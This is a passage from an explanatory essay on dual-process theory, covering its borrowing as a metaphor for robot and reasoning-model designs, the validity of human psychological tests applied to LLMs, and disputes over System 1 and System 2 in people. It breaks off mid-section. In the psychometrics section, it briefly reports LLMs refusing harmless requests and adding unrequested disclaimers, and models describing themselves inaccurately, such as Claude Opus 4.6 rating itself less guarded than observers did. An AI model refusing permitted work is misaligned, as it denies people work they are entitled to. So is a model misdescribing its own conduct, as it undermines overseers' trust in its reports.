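*From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) tied the two-part design to the psychology, proposing that if dual-process theory plays a central role in how people deal with the world, robots could use a similar approach. That condition turned out to be unnecessary. *OpenHelix* recounts that one team introduced the design and another was the first to bring in dual-process theory, as a "personified explanation" of it. *Fast-in-Slow* (2025), which presents another robot model and cites Kahneman, treats the best ratio between the two speeds as a question for experiments.

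Figure has since extended the vocabulary to suit its engineering. *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, adds a "System 0", a network that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second and replaces 109,504 lines of handwritten code. Kahneman described only Systems 1 and 2, but a robotics company doesn't need his theory to justify adding another. The design doesn't need the names either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* divides the work similarly between an "embodied reasoning" model and a "vision-language-action" model.

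### System 2 Thinking as an umbrella term

AI researchers have several names for letting a trained model do extra computation before it answers, including "test-time compute", "inference-time scaling" and "reasoning". In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues propose calling all of it "System 2 Thinking". They define this, without reference to people, as the average of P(F)/P(F₀) − 1, where P(F₀) is the model's performance with the least computation that gives a valid answer and P(F) is its performance with more. A model whose accuracy rises from 40 to 50 percent scores 0.25, a 25 percent improvement.

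Gladstone and colleagues defend the name "System 2 Thinking" by comparing it with "learning". A nearest-neighbour program classifies a new case by finding the most similar cases in its memory. This is far simpler than what a student does, yet researchers call it learning, and the whole field is called machine learning. "System 2 Thinking" could be used just as flexibly. Gladstone and colleagues accept that human System 2 is much deeper and more complex than their methods, and that researchers still debate whether extra computation captures it.

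The comparison is fair up to a point. People can say that a nearest-neighbour program learns without expecting poor sleep to impair its memory. But "learning" was an everyday word long before it was a technical one, whereas "System 2" comes from a particular theory and implies the properties that theory lists. One of the three reasons Gladstone and colleagues give for the name is that it connects their work to cognitive science. That connection also tempts readers to apply findings about people to the machine.

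Because their definition measures improvement, extra computation that makes the answers worse counts as negative System 2 Thinking, and extra computation that changes nothing counts as none. But a person who thinks hard and still gets the answer wrong has deliberated. The definition therefore includes the fallacy that Evans and Stanovich warn about, equating deliberate thinking with good answers.

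The experiments don't depend on the name. An energy-based transformer learns to score how well a proposed next token fits the preceding text. It starts with a random proposal and adjusts it step by step to improve the score. It can "think" longer by taking more steps, or by making several proposals and keeping the one that scores best. Extra computation improved its predictions by up to 29 percent, while a standard transformer, which can't spend more computation on a single token, didn't improve. The gains were larger on text that differed more from the training data. Gladstone and colleagues looked for this pattern because psychologists associate System 2 with unfamiliar situations, which is a sensible use of a human idea as a hypothesis. The evidence for it comes from small models and five datasets.

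### What plainer terms would lose

"Test-time compute" describes these experiments more exactly, but it means little to outsiders, and it names an amount of computation without indicating what the model does with it, such as checking a result or trying another approach. The other two reasons Gladstone and colleagues give for their term are that it is easier for newcomers and that "test time" becomes unclear when a model keeps learning while in use. Both are reasonable, although "thinking for longer" would be about as easy to understand. Brown first explained reasoning this way in the Sequoia Capital interview, before bringing in the two systems.

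"Test-time compute" also wouldn't describe Helix, whose two parts differ in size, speed and task, though "planner" and "motor controller" would. "System 1" and "System 2" have the advantage of covering both cases, but they refer to a different distinction in each.

| Source | "System 1" | "System 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony and colleagues | A network that chooses moves without looking ahead | A tree search |
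| Bengio | Deep learning as of 2019 | Future deep learning that reasons and plans |
| Li and colleagues | LLMs without long working, including GPT-4 | Reasoning models such as o1 |
| Figure | A small, fast motor network | A large, slower vision-language model |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* | Models that return a decision in one or a few passes | LLMs in general, including GPT-4 |

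Li and colleagues classify models by whether they work through intermediate steps, which makes GPT-4 System 1 because it mostly doesn't. Haggai Roitman's *Hitchhiker's Guide* classifies them by how many passes through the network an answer takes, which makes GPT-4 System 2 because an LLM needs one pass for every token. Both classifications are consistent, and no experiment could show that either is wrong. But a reader who takes one source's claim that "System 2 models" are slow or accurate and applies it to the other's "System 2 models" may be thinking of the wrong models.

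### Where the label becomes a claim

Besides classifying models, Li and colleagues report that reasoning models perform at expert level in mathematics and coding, and then describe them as "showcasing human-like cognitive abilities". Test scores can support the claim about performance, but expert performance doesn't show that a model's cognitive abilities are human-like. A pocket calculator outperforms accountants at long division, for example, but uses a different method. Li and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models are less biased, but this doesn't follow from their evidence, which is about people.

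The best support for a resemblance comes from what the models write. Li and colleagues note that o1 and o3 use phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on", and interpret them as careful checking. But when the developers of Marco-o1, another reasoning model, used tree search to construct long chains of thought, they inserted a sentence saying that the model might have made a mistake and should start again. A model could learn to write that sentence without learning to find mistakes, so only experiments on the models can establish whether their longer reasoning works as dual-process theory predicts.

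Li and colleagues didn't need the psychology for their survey's main purpose. In a footnote, they define reasoning as answering questions that involve "complex, multi-step processes with intermediate steps". That definition is enough to separate o1 from GPT-4o, and it implies nothing about bias or human likeness.

Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* uses the metaphor more carefully. It borrows the names "System 1" and "System 2" as a "conceptual analogy" for sorting AI systems by how they compute, and explicitly does not claim that neural networks work like human minds. Roitman acknowledges that psychologists dispute the theory and cautions against "reifying" the two systems, or treating them as distinct parts of the mind. Roitman bases the case for fast models on measurements of machines instead. A specialised model can decide whether an email is spam in 10 to 70 milliseconds,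 while an LLM typically takes between half a second and five seconds.

Roitman also calculates how many runs it takes to estimate a probability by asking an LLM the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. Getting within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence can take 385 runs, whereas a specialised model gives its estimate in one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLMs, because a developer with access to a model's token probabilities can sometimes read off the chance of "yes" after a single pass. Still, engineers can settle this disagreement about machines by measuring them.

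Roitman recommends System 1 models partly because their probabilities can be better calibrated than those of LLMs, meaning that events they rate at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Anyone who took the guide's names as evidence would wrongly expect biased probabilities, because its table of human traits lists biases as the typical errors of System 1. The recommendation doesn't conflict with the table, because Roitman bases it on how developers train these models, with scoring rules under which a model does best by reporting the true probability.

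## The case for studying AI systems on their own terms

Personality, anxiety and moral judgment are harder to measure than a model's speed or calibration, so researchers who look for them in LLMs usually borrow tests that psychologists wrote for people. Critics argue that the scores have no established meaning until someone shows that the tests work on models. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

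### Whether the items hang together

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is named for in the kind of subject taking it. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so people rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues write the assumed relationship as X = α + λξ + ε, where X is the answer to one item, ξ is the person's extraversion, α is the item's baseline and ε is noise. The loading, λ, is how strongly the answer depends on extraversion.

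Psychologists estimate the loadings by giving the items to a sample of the intended population, such as English-speaking adults. If extraversion drives the answers, people who call themselves talkative should also tend to say they like parties and deny preferring to be alone. The loadings hold only for that population. To compare its scores with another group's, researchers need evidence of measurement invariance, which means equally extraverted members of the two groups have the same chance of giving each answer.

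Language models often fail a much simpler check. Some agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts, as Lin notes in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), a review of psychological research on LLMs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites correlations between average agreement with statements worded in favour of a trait and with statements worded against it. These correlations should be negative, and in people they run from −0.69 to −0.82. In LLMs they run from +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agrees more with one kind of statement also agrees more with its opposite. This response bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's.

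Such a model can still get a human-looking score. Suppose it answers 4 on all ten extraversion items, five of which are reverse-worded. Scoring turns the five reversed answers into 2s, so the average is 3. In one reference sample, human averages on the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a careless researcher could report that the model has a normal human personality.

Questionnaires on different subjects also overlap heavily when models answer them. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 LLMs 45 questionnaires on subjects that included empathy, mindfulness and controlling emotions. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation in scores. Plisiecki and colleagues call it the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model claims bodily sensations and an inner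 life. It also partly reflects the model's willingness to give socially undesirable answers. Two models with different empathy scores may therefore differ mainly in whether they will claim to have feelings.

An obvious remedy is to write questionnaires for LLMs. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things LLMs do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing for the same five traits. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of LLM judges, so observers could detect differences between the models. Claude Opus 4.6, for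 example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The result counts against asking models about themselves, even with questions written for LLMs.

*MindShift* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire. Prompts that pushed large models towards or away from a trait moved their scores in the expected direction at least 95 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the models understand the items and can play a part. But an actor could produce the same shifts, and the result doesn't establish what a score means when nobody has assigned the model a part. Even an assigned personality may not last, since *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) reports that personality scores in LLMs change with paraphrasing, item order and the preceding conversation.

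### More evidence for stronger claims

Lin's review proposes a "dual-validity framework", which combines standards from psychometrics (the study of psychological measurement) and causal inference. Researchers use psychometrics to work out what a score means, and causal inference to work out whether the experimenter's change caused the difference in results. LLM studies often need both sets of standards, because the same answer is a measurement and the outcome of an experiment.

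Lin describes a pricing experiment that shows how the causal part can go wrong. When researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8, the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were different too, and its simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose. The researchers got a sensible demand curve only after they explained the experiment to the model, and that explanation may have changed what they were measuring.

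The framework asks for more evidence as the claim gets stronger, and each row of the table adds to the requirements above it.

| Use of the LLM | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The LLM sorts diary entries by mood | Accuracy against known answers, and stability when the prompt changes |
| Behavioural characterization | "This model is anxious" | Reliable scores, evidence that they measure anxiety, and controls for wording and settings |
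| Human simulation | "This model answers as anxious people do" | A match with human data that survives changes of format, task and population |
| Cognitive modelling | "This model shows how anxiety works in people" | Evidence that the model's internal processes are informative about human ones |

Reliability comes first because it limits how strongly a test can correlate with any outcome. That correlation can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can reach at most about 0.63. But a reliable score may still be meaningless. A clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, but that reading barely narrows down the water's temperature.

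Researchers also need to know how a model arrives at its answers. Llama 2 70B, an LLM from Meta, beat both people and GPT-4 on a test of recognizing a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realizing it. The model had a fixed tendency to say that the speaker didn't know, which happened to be the right answer. When researchers added stories that implied the speaker did know, it didn't adjust its answers. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a pattern that researchers mistake for a psychological trait.

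Lin would replace human constructs with "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in explanations without assuming human mechanisms. An analog of anxiety might consist of hesitation, negative language and frequent expressions of uncertainty, with no claim that the model feels threatened. Some human constructs may need less revision than this suggests. When one team inferred LLMs' values from their free writing instead of questionnaire answers, the results largely reproduced the structure that a leading theory of human values predicts. A poor fit on a questionnaire can therefore mean the researchers chose the wrong method, as Lin acknowledges.

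### Away from the training data

Schröder and colleagues argue that any resemblance between LLMs and people should break down in unfamiliar situations. A trained network can be expected to generalize to new data that resembles its training data, and they argue that for an LLM this means similar sequences of tokens, not similar meanings. "Good" and "bad" are opposites, for instance, but they appear in similar sentences, and most earlier language models treated them as similar. A model that has learned from thousands of published experiments may therefore answer a familiar question as people do, but give much the same answer to a similarly worded question with a different meaning. Schröder and colleagues found such divergences in their own rewording experiment.

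This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace human participants with LLMs, because researchers run new studies when nobody knows how people will respond. Checking the model's answers would require the human data that the model was supposed to replace.

The argument shows that we can't assume models will give human-like answers to new questions, but it doesn't show that they won't. Some models do learn rules that go beyond the wording of their examples. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes models that made verbs agree with their subjects even when many words came between them, although their training text always placed the subject next to the verb. Researchers therefore have to measure how far a resemblance extends for each behaviour. A match on a famous experiment is weak evidence about what a model will do in a situation that nobody has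 written about.

### A reproducibility crisis of its own

Machine psychology may also repeat the mistakes that produced psychology's failed replications. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) give this warning in *R.U.Psycho?* and call much of the early work "haphazard". Results depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the answer options, and the version and size of the model. Papers often don't document the settings used, and the test itself may be in the training data.

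Schelb and colleagues demonstrate some of these faults with the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four possible answers each. A Llama model scored as moderately depressed and GPT-4o mini as having a mild mood disturbance. When the researchers reversed the order of the answers and adjusted the scoring to match, both models moved to a less severe category. The researchers also posed the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Aya-23, a model from Cohere, called diverting it permissible in 2.8 percent of its answers but chose to divert it in 30.4 percent. In an equivalent story about a crashing plane, it chose to act every time. Only two of the 15 models answered consistently across all three versions. Many of these models were small and all are now old, so we can infer little about current systems from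 the particular scores, but researchers still need to vary the wording and the order of the answers.

Lin also identifies two statistical faults in experiments on LLMs. These experiments are so cheap that a researcher can try dozens of prompts and report only the one that worked. With 20 independent prompts and no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches the usual significance threshold is about 64 percent. Researchers also treat 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants. Those answers can show precisely how the model responds to one prompt, but they are still a sample of one model.

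Cheap experiments are also easy to repeat. Schelb and colleagues offer software that records an experiment's models, prompts and settings in a single file. Another team can rerun the file to check the original report, or change the wording or the model to test whether the finding holds more widely. Psychologists rarely have such an easy way to do both. However, a company can update or withdraw a model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment exactly.

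### "Just a next-token predictor"

Some critics go further and say that LLMs have no thoughts or beliefs to measure because they are "just" next-token predictors. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) reply in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that this conclusion needs an argument. By the same reasoning, people would be "just next-child producers", because evolution selected their ancestors for reproduction. A simple objective can produce a complicated system, and developers also train most current LLMs on other objectives.

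Hussain and colleagues grant that evolution and text prediction differ in important ways, and they don't claim to show that LLMs think. They want critics to say which capacity an LLM lacks, and to judge people and machines by the same standard. Critics who argue that an LLM has only the form of language and not its meaning have named such a capacity, so the rebuttal doesn't apply to their argument.

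*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two more developed arguments. According to the first, a model lacks an ability if it passes a test and then fails a trivial variation of it. Grzankowski and colleagues accept such failures as evidence but point out that they can have other causes. Models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters, which is closer to a problem of perception than of reasoning. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

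The other argument, that a model's training or arithmetic already explains its behaviour without any need for beliefs, would apply to humans too. Neurons explain human behaviour in the same sense, and few people conclude that humans have no beliefs. "It predicts the next token" is also compatible with any output, so we can't use it to predict which problems a model will solve. The claim that a model can track what people believe does yield predictions, which may turn out to be wrong.

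Grzankowski and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism" that would allow talk of an LLM's beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, in which a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on behaviour. They are much more cautious about consciousness, because training on human descriptions of experience could fully explain why a model writes such descriptions. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever go further and hold that sophisticated LLMs fully possess understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions.

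The replies succeed against the quick dismissal. The positive case for modest inflationism is weaker, because it starts from people's readiness to talk about LLMs as if they had minds. People talked similarly about ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, and they would talk this way about a system trained on human writing whether or not it had beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that scientific evidence could overturn the everyday view.

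### Minds and measurements

None of this makes the questionnaires valid for LLMs, because human tests could fail to measure LLMs' minds even if LLMs have them. Sühr and colleagues reject only the tests. They say that nobody can prove LLMs lack personality, and that researchers can only check whether the human model of personality fits LLMs' answers.

One of the two denials implies the other, but not the reverse. Lin cites an account of validity on which a test measures an attribute only if the subject has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. On that account, if LLMs have nothing that counts as anxiety, no test can measure their anxiety. But a test that fails on LLMs doesn't show that they lack the attribute. Both the people and the LLM judges found that Contreras's models differed in how guarded they were, and the questionnaire didn't detect the difference.

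Someone can believe that LLMs have beliefs and desires and still reject their personality scores. A sceptic about machine minds can also use a test that reliably predicts which models will refuse a request, without calling the result a personality. Both would need evidence from experiments on LLMs before applying a human finding to them. Even if large replications showed that anxious people take fewer risks, that would give no reason to expect caution from an LLM with a high anxiety score, unless experiments had also shown that the score tracks something that makes LLMs cautious.

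## Whether people have a System 1 and a System 2

Psychologists disagree about whether people have two systems, mainly because they have different explanations for the wrong answers many people give to problems like the bat and ball. Failed replications are only a small part of the reason. People might have two kinds of thinking, one kind that can be brief or prolonged, or a variety of processes that don't divide neatly into two groups.

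### Features that come apart

By the late 1990s, psychologists in several fields had proposed about a dozen theories of two kinds of thinking, often without knowing about one another's work. In 1999 Stanovich brought them together under the neutral names System 1 and System 2, and listed the features that the theories attributed to each. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, give a later version of the list, which includes these pairs:

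| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow |
| Control | Automatic | Controlled |
| Awareness | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Capacity | High, with many processes at once | Limited, with one step at a time |
| Typical answers | Biased | Correct by the rules of logic or probability |
| Link with intelligence | None | Positive correlation |
| Working memory | Not required | Required |

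Working memory is the small mental store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds.

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that these features don't always occur together, and that two-system theories were unclear and had too little evidence behind them. If the features did always occur together, the names would be very informative, because anyone who saw a person answer quickly could infer that the thinking was automatic, unconscious and probably biased. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer later quantified the objection by noting that six paired features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and a strict two-system theory allows only two of them.

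Kaj Sotala's essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* describes counterexamples that David Melnikoff and John Bargh collected in 2018. A skilled typist starts typing intentionally but doesn't consciously choose each key. In the bat-and-ball problem, the answer of 10 cents comes to mind whether people want it or not, and no experimenter has found a way to make them think of 8 or 13 cents first. Yet it comes only to people who are trying to solve the problem, so the process is both intentional and uncontrollable. Unconscious learning can also be less efficient than conscious learning, as when people slowly pick up a pattern they could have learned at once from a simple verbal rule.

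These cases show that the features don't always occur together. The features could still be strongly correlated, but Melnikoff and Bargh point out that nobody had measured the correlation.

### Working memory as the dividing line

Evans and Stanovich accept many of the counterexamples but reply that few theories in psychology could pass a test that allows only two of 64 combinations of features. They define the two types of processing by a few features and treat the rest as typical but not essential. On their account, Type 2 processing relies heavily on working memory and makes hypothetical thinking possible, while Type 1 processing runs by itself once triggered. Hypothetical thinking requires what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to imagine a situation without confusing it with the real one. In Sotala's example, someone who sees an apple in a tree can imagine knocking it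 down with a stone and still know that it is on its branch.

Speed and correctness are no longer part of the definition. An experienced sports fan can predict a result well without much reflection, and someone who reasons carefully from a wrong rule will slowly reach a wrong answer. Evans and Stanovich expect Type 1 processing to do well where practice has taught people reliable cues, and badly where there are no such cues or where someone else, such as an advertiser, arranges the cues for profit. They have stopped using the names System 1 and System 2 because the names suggest exactly two systems in the brain, whereas Type 1 processing includes things as different as emotional reactions and well-practised skills.

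Much of their evidence that the distinction is real comes from belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. But in experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, people accepted arguments like this 71 percent of the time. They accepted arguments of the same form only 10 percent of the time when the conclusion was unbelievable, such as that some millionaires are not rich. For valid arguments, the rates were 89 percent with a believable conclusion and 56 percent with an unbelievable one.

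Belief and logic therefore affect people's answers, but Evans and Stanovich agree with their critics that two influences don't require two kinds of processing. They rely more on experiments that interfere with deliberation. Time pressure and having to do a memory task at the same time both make people less logical and increase the influence of belief. If these conditions only made the problems harder, people should guess more, and belief should lose influence along with logic. Brain imaging studies also find that different regions are active when people answer logically than when they follow their beliefs. People with higher cognitive ability are better at resisting belief bias, although one study found this only when the experimenters told them to reason logically.

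This is good evidence that people often need working memory to answer unfamiliar problems logically. It is weaker evidence for two distinct kinds of thinking, because a single process could use simple rules when working memory is busy and more demanding ones when it is free. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible, partly because most people can explain the reasoning behind a correct answer, while nobody they know of has cited belief bias as the reason for a wrong one. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, counters that Evans and Stanovich's model looks much like the single-process account they reject.

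The new definition of Type 2 processing is easier to defend than the old list, but it supports fewer inferences. Under the old list, a person's use of Type 2 processing was a reason to expect a correct answer. Now it implies only that the person used working memory, and whether that helps depends on the problem and on what the person has learned.

### Correct answers within three seconds

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) criticises what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce the logical answer when intuition and logic conflict. This assumption survives in Evans and Stanovich's version. Suppose you win a prize if you draw a red marble, and you can draw from a tray of 10 marbles with one red or a tray of 100 with nine red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10 percent against 9, but people often choose the large one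 because it has more red marbles. According to the standard account, the large tray is the intuitive choice, and people have to deliberate to compare the ratios.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested this assumption by asking people to answer each problem immediately and then again with unlimited time. Their four online experiments had 419 participants. One type of problem described a group of, for example, 995 engineers and five boxers, and said that one member was strong. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour an engineer, which Bago and De Neys counted as the correct answer. The other problems were either valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions or invalid arguments with believable ones. Participants also answered control problems, in which the intuitive answer was correct.

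The design works only if the first answer really is intuitive. A separate group had needed just under three seconds on average to read a problem and click on an answer without trying to solve it, so two of the experiments gave participants three seconds for the first answer. In two experiments, participants also had to remember a pattern of four dots while they gave it, which occupies working memory. One of the four experiments used both restrictions, and one used neither. The results for the conflict problems, averaged over the four experiments, were as follows:

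| First answer, then final answer | Group problems | Logical arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Correct, correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct, wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People most often gave a wrong answer both times, as the standard account predicts. But it also predicts that people reach the correct answer by overriding a wrong one, and this was rare. When the final answer was correct, the first answer had already been correct in 74.8 percent of cases for the group problems and 87.6 percent for the arguments. Neither the time limit nor the dots made it less common for both answers to be correct.

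Some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. Suppose every first answer was either a guess, which is correct half the time, or the intuitive answer, which is correct on control problems and wrong on conflict problems. Accuracy on the two kinds of problem would then add up to 100 percent. It actually added up to about 126 percent for the group problems (33.2 + 92.8) and 123 percent for the arguments (45.9 + 77.3). People who followed the numbers or the logic, and so were correct on both kinds, would account for the excess if they gave about a quarter of the first answers. So people did sometimes reason correctly in a few seconds. But by the same calculation, about half of the correct first answers to the conflicting arguments were luck, so the figure of 87.6 percent overstates how logical intuition was.

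Another objection, mentioned in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, is that participants may have managed to deliberate before their first answer. De Neys replies that the experiments that seemed to support exclusivity used the same restrictions, usually one at a time, and that tightening them rarely changes the results. But no dual-process theory specifies how short a time limit or how heavy a memory load rules out deliberation, so De Neys accepts that experiments like these can't disprove exclusivity.

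The older evidence for exclusivity has also weakened, partly because of failed replications. Several large studies found that restricting deliberation had no effect on people's moral choices or their willingness to cooperate. In one review, the average effect on cooperation was about 3 percent. In one of the largest studies of reasoning biases, restricting deliberation lowered accuracy from 62 to 52 percent. So deliberation helps, but most of the people who answered correctly could apparently do so without much of it.

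The journal published 34 commentaries alongside De Neys's article. In one, *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, Low, Butterfill and Michael argue that research on mindreading, the ability to work out what other people think, provides abundant evidence for exclusivity. So exclusivity could fail for logic puzzles but hold elsewhere. For example, a fast process might track where someone last saw an object but be unable to represent that the person has mistaken it for something else.

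Another commentary calls De Neys's version of exclusivity too strong, because even if intuition can generate both answers, people may be more likely to choose one of them after deliberating. The two-response data are compatible with this weaker version, but the effect was small. Accuracy on the conflict problems rose between the first and final answers from 33 to 40 percent for the groups and from 46 to 48 percent for the arguments.

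### Deciding when to deliberate

Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain how people know when to deliberate. Deliberation takes effort, so people should save it for cases where their intuition may be wrong. But if only deliberation can produce the competing answer, they can't notice a conflict until they have already deliberated. Some theorists add a third system that compares the answers, but it would still have to wait for the deliberate answer. Others propose that both systems run all the time. That would waste effort on easy questions, and people would still have to wait for the slow answer before they could compare it with the quick one.

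De Neys proposes that intuition can supply both answers, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A person's uncertainty is U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|, where I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths, and deliberation begins when U exceeds some threshold. Say the threshold is 0.8. If someone's intuition for the large tray has a strength of 0.9 and their intuition for the small tray 0.4, U is 0.5 and they choose the large tray without deliberating. If years of working with fractions have raised the second intuition to 0.8, U is 0.9 and they start to deliberate. Deliberation then changes the strengths, for instance by suppressing one answer or finding a reason for it, and stops when U falls below the threshold. With enough practice, the correct intuition becomes so dominant that deliberation is unnecessary.

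Some evidence suggests that people sense the conflict. Even those who give the wrong answer tend to take longer and feel less confident on conflict problems than on control problems, although a few studies didn't find this. The formula is only a sketch. For example, it assigns the same maximum uncertainty to two strong, equal intuitions as to two barely noticeable ones. De Neys doesn't take sides on whether intuition and deliberation are two kinds of process or one, and considers exclusivity a problem for both views.

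### Deliberation as a chain of fast steps

Sotala's essay suggests that Type 2 processing consists largely of Type 1 steps that working memory links together. Most adults know at once that 2 + 2 = 4 but have to work out 17 × 24. They might start with 10 × 24 = 240, which is nearly automatic, and remember the result while they work out that 7 × 24 = 168. Adding the two gives 408. No single step needs much thought, and most of the effort goes into remembering results and choosing the next step.

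Sotala analyses ten of Kahneman's own examples of System 2 in the same way. A reader counting the letter "a" on a page, for instance, recognises each "a" automatically and uses working memory to keep count. On this view, Type 2 processing corrects a bias only if the person has learned a suitable rule and recognises when to apply it. People can learn bad rules too, so Type 2 processing is not inherently more accurate. Sotala's account fits Evans and Stanovich's definition, though they don't draw this conclusion. The account relies partly on introspection about which steps feel automatic, so it is better as an explanation of how deliberation could work than as proof that it works this way.

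*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* represents slow thinking as long chains of thought, which come from the same network as quick answers rather than from a separate System 2. On this account, both "10 cents" and the equation for the two prices are likely continuations in the bat-and-ball problem. A person experiences the competition between them as uncertainty and has learned to respond to uncertainty by thinking step by step.

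This model can explain why a memory task interferes with deliberation. Someone rehearsing a list of digits has to keep bringing them back to mind, which interrupts their chain of thought each time. An immediate answer comes too quickly to be interrupted. In this model, deliberation can also increase bias. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a supporter of gun control looks at crime figures and correctly calculates that they count against a ban on guns. The supporter then decides that the calculation must be misleading and uses further thought to find a reason to dismiss it.

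To test this model against dual-process theory, researchers would need a case in which the two predict different behaviour.

### The priming studies in Kahneman's book

Few of these arguments depend on the social priming experiments, which did most to damage the reputation of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Kahneman used them in one chapter to illustrate how System 1 works outside awareness, and told readers that "disbelief is not an option". In a well-known experiment that Bargh and two colleagues published in 1996, students who had worked with words related to old age walked more slowly down a corridor.

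In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with more participants and automatic timing, and found no effect. They found one only when they led the experimenters to expect slow walking. Other social priming results later failed to replicate. In 2016, however, Weingarten and colleagues combined 352 effects from 133 studies of word priming and found an average effect size (d) of about 0.35. But a 2022 reanalysis that tried to correct for unpublished failures estimated that only about 12 percent of the significant results would replicate.

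Kahneman conceded the point in 2017, writing, "I placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few participants. He added that the effects couldn't be as large or as robust as the chapter had suggested. His concession covered only the book's priming research. The failures remove a striking illustration of System 1, but belief bias and the two-response results come from different experiments. Bargh's later objection to the list of paired features is largely unaffected, since most of the counterexamples don't involve priming.

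Semantic priming, the effect of one word on the recognition of another, is also unaffected. Many laboratories have found that people recognise "nurse" as a word slightly faster after reading "doctor" than after reading "bread". The difference is only a few hundredths of a second, but experimenters can measure it by testing each person on many pairs of words. Comparing each person's own responses removes the differences between fast and slow readers, and averaging reduces the noise. The walking experiment measured each student's behaviour after a single treatment and compared different groups of students, so it needed far more participants to give a reliable result.

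Semantic priming requires only that reading a word makes related words easier to recognise. For the walking effect to occur, the words would also have to bring a stereotype to mind, and the stereotype would have to change how the students moved. Semantic priming can therefore be real even if those later steps don't happen.

### The claim most researchers accept

Most parties to the dispute about dual-process theory would accept the weaker claim that people answer some questions immediately and work out others in steps, holding intermediate results in working memory. Working in steps usually takes longer, and it is harder to do during another memory task. It sometimes changes the first answer, though not always for the better. With practice, people can come to answer the same question immediately. De Neys notes that single-process and dual-process theorists both study how intuition and deliberation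 interact, but disagree about whether the two differ in kind or only in degree.

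## Whether reasoning models have a System 2

Reasoning models clearly answer some questions at once and work through others in steps. Most parties to the dispute about human reasoning accept that people do the same. If "System 2" means only the ability to work in steps, o1 and its successors have one. Dual-process theories usually claim more. If those further claims apply to models, deliberate answers should come from a separate mechanism, more deliberation should lead to fewer intuitive errors, and deliberation should worsen performance on some tasks, as psychologists have reported in people.

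In many experiments, more reasoning reduces intuitive errors, but researchers have also found many tasks on which it hurts performance. Both results follow from how LLMs compute, so we could expect them even without dual-process theory. A separate mechanism would be better evidence of a System 2, but of the theory's predictions, that one has the least support.

### Why intermediate text helps

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks that send their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A transformer works on all the tokens of its input in parallel, so a single pass can do an enormous amount of arithmetic. But when each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps a pass can do, because each layer can use results only from earlier layers. Suppose a question describes 200 swaps of three cups and asks where the ball ends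 up. Each swap acts on the result of the previous one, so a 60-layer network that has to answer immediately will run out of layers unless it has learned a shortcut.

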